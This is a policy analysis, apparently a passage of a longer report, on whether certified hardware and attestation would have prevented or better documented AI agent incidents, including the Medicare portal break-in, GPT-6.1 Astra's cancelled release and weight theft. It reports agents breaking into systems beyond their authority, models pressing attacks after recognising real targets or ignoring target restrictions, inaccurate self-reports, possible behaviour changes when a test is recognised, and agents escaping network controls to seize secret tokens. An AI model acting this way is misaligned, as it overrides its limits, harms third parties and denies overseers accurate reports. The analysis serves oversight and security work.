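On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It opened public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

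Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from documents released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of past tests and training runs. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a public address for security tips. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

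Certified machines at OpenAI would probably not have prevented the break-in. An agent researching medical spending presumably had permission to go online, so a report on its network settings would have looked correct. OpenAI had known about the break-in for at least 29 days before sending the email, so poor records did not cause the delay. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the break-in might not have come to light without the email.

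A tamper-evident log could have proved when OpenAI's staff first recorded the incident, which would help a court or regulator judge the delay but would not have shortened it. If an Australian official had held the log's latest hash in August, the official would have learned nothing about Medicare from it, because a hash does not reveal a record's contents.

Disclosure requires a duty to report and a way to notice incidents quickly. OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, it also said that it now monitors models in real time during training, which had allowed it to tell the New South Wales state government about another breach within 48 hours. A law could go further and require a certified monitor to notify a regulator automatically. The company would then have less control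 over the timing, but someone would have to decide which events were serious enough to report, and the regulator would have to deal with false alarms.

### A model that does not keep to its limits

In Anthropic's incidents, three models in the same kind of open environment reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that it had reached a real company, but continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but concluded that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased model stopped when it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison. Even so, a certificate for the machines would have been equally valid in all three cases.

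GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a failure in the model alone. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but cancelled after internal tests. According to Mint, citing the Wall Street Journal, the model sometimes carried on without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of its own work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was also better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks.

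OpenAI's staff found these problems by testing the model's behaviour, and inspecting a chip could not have revealed them. The UK's AI Security Institute also had to rely on behavioural tests for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra continued even after the instructions had restricted it to a list of targets. The institute tested it without OpenAI's usual safeguards and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

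Certified infrastructure could still make such decisions easier to check. The public account of the GPT-6.1 tests comes from OpenAI. An attested evaluation could let an outsider confirm the results without receiving the weights. Attested serving could later show that a particular machine was not running the shelved model, but it could not rule out that another machine was.

### Theft of weights

Hardware security contributes most directly to safety by making a model's weights harder to steal. A thief with a copy can remove the model's safeguards and run it where the developer cannot monitor it or switch it off.

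*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, RAND, 2024) defines five security levels by the attackers a developer could probably keep out. Level 1 covers amateurs, level 3 covers criminal groups and insiders, and level 5 covers the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The paper recommends confidential computing, among other measures, and says the highest level will probably require new hardware and strict limits on how fast data can leave.

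With confidential computing, an intruder who copies the encrypted weights gets nothing usable, because the developer releases the key only to machines that pass attestation. A log of key releases would also show which machines had decrypted the weights. The intruder could still try to change the rule that decides which machines qualify, so no administrator should be able to do so alone. Someone with physical access to a machine could forge its attestation report with an attack like TEE.fail. A customer could also train another model on the original's answers without access to the weights.

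A limit on outgoing data is simpler and may be easier to certify. If each of Llama 4 Maverick's 400 billion weights takes up 8 bits, an intruder could copy them all in about 53 minutes at one gigabit a second. At one megabit a second, it would take 37 days. At that rate, an intruder could have copied less than a third of the weights in the 11 days before OpenAI's decisive alert in July. Such a low limit would suit a research cluster but not a service with millions of users.

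The July incident also showed that an intruder may be an AI agent already running inside the company. The agents that gained control of part of OpenAI's network on 19 July obtained login tokens for the service that stored the company's secrets. OpenAI afterwards moved the research model's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. A company that kept its weights in restricted storage from the start would have less reason to worry about them if an agent escaped its controls.

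| Case | Main failures | Would certified low-level systems have prevented it? | Would they have improved the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Isolation and model behaviour | Probably not, though they could have limited the damage inside OpenAI | Yes, if the log was beyond the agents' reach |
| Anthropic's connected test machines | Configuration | Only if the machines measured the network setting and the verifier knew the right value | Yes, by identifying the connected machines |
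| Medicare portal | Model behaviour and late disclosure | Probably not | Slightly, by proving when OpenAI recorded the incident |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Model behaviour | No, but behavioural tests led OpenAI to cancel the release | Yes, if outsiders could confirm the test results |
| Theft of weights (general case) | Isolation | Often, against an intruder without physical access | Yes, by showing which machines received the key |

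### Reading too much into a certificate

A hardware certificate could lead to more failures if people mistake it for assurance about the model. Suppose an agent exceeds its authority in one task out of 1,000. A hospital that gives the agent 1,000 tasks a month can expect about one such case a month. If the hospital increases that to 20,000 tasks because the agent "runs on certified hardware", it can expect about 20 cases, even though the agent's failure rate hasn't changed.

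AI companies would have an obvious reason to advertise a certificate more prominently than its limits. The history of security certificates, including one for Windows that assumed friendly users, suggests that they would do so.

Supporters of attestation can rightly reply that behavioural tests mean little unless the tested model is the one in use. This applies to the model's instructions and surrounding software as well as its weights. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that using the instructions and software customers get could reduce a model's tendency to attack systems outside its task by a factor of more than 100. Someone who knew only the weights could therefore misjudge the risk a hundredfold, so the machine would have to measure the instructions and software too.

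Attestation would also show when a test result was out of date. GPT-6.1 Astra was an update to a model OpenAI had already released, but it was worse at staying within its limits. If OpenAI had released it, a customer who checked the hash would have known that tests of the earlier version no longer applied.

This makes attestation a useful companion to behavioural testing, but people could still misread a certificate. A certification body could reduce that risk by stating on the certificate's first page that it covers the hardware and firmware, not the model's behaviour. Behavioural results would go in a separate report that identified the exact weights and setup tested and said whether the safeguards were on. A customer about to use an untested combination should find no such report for it.
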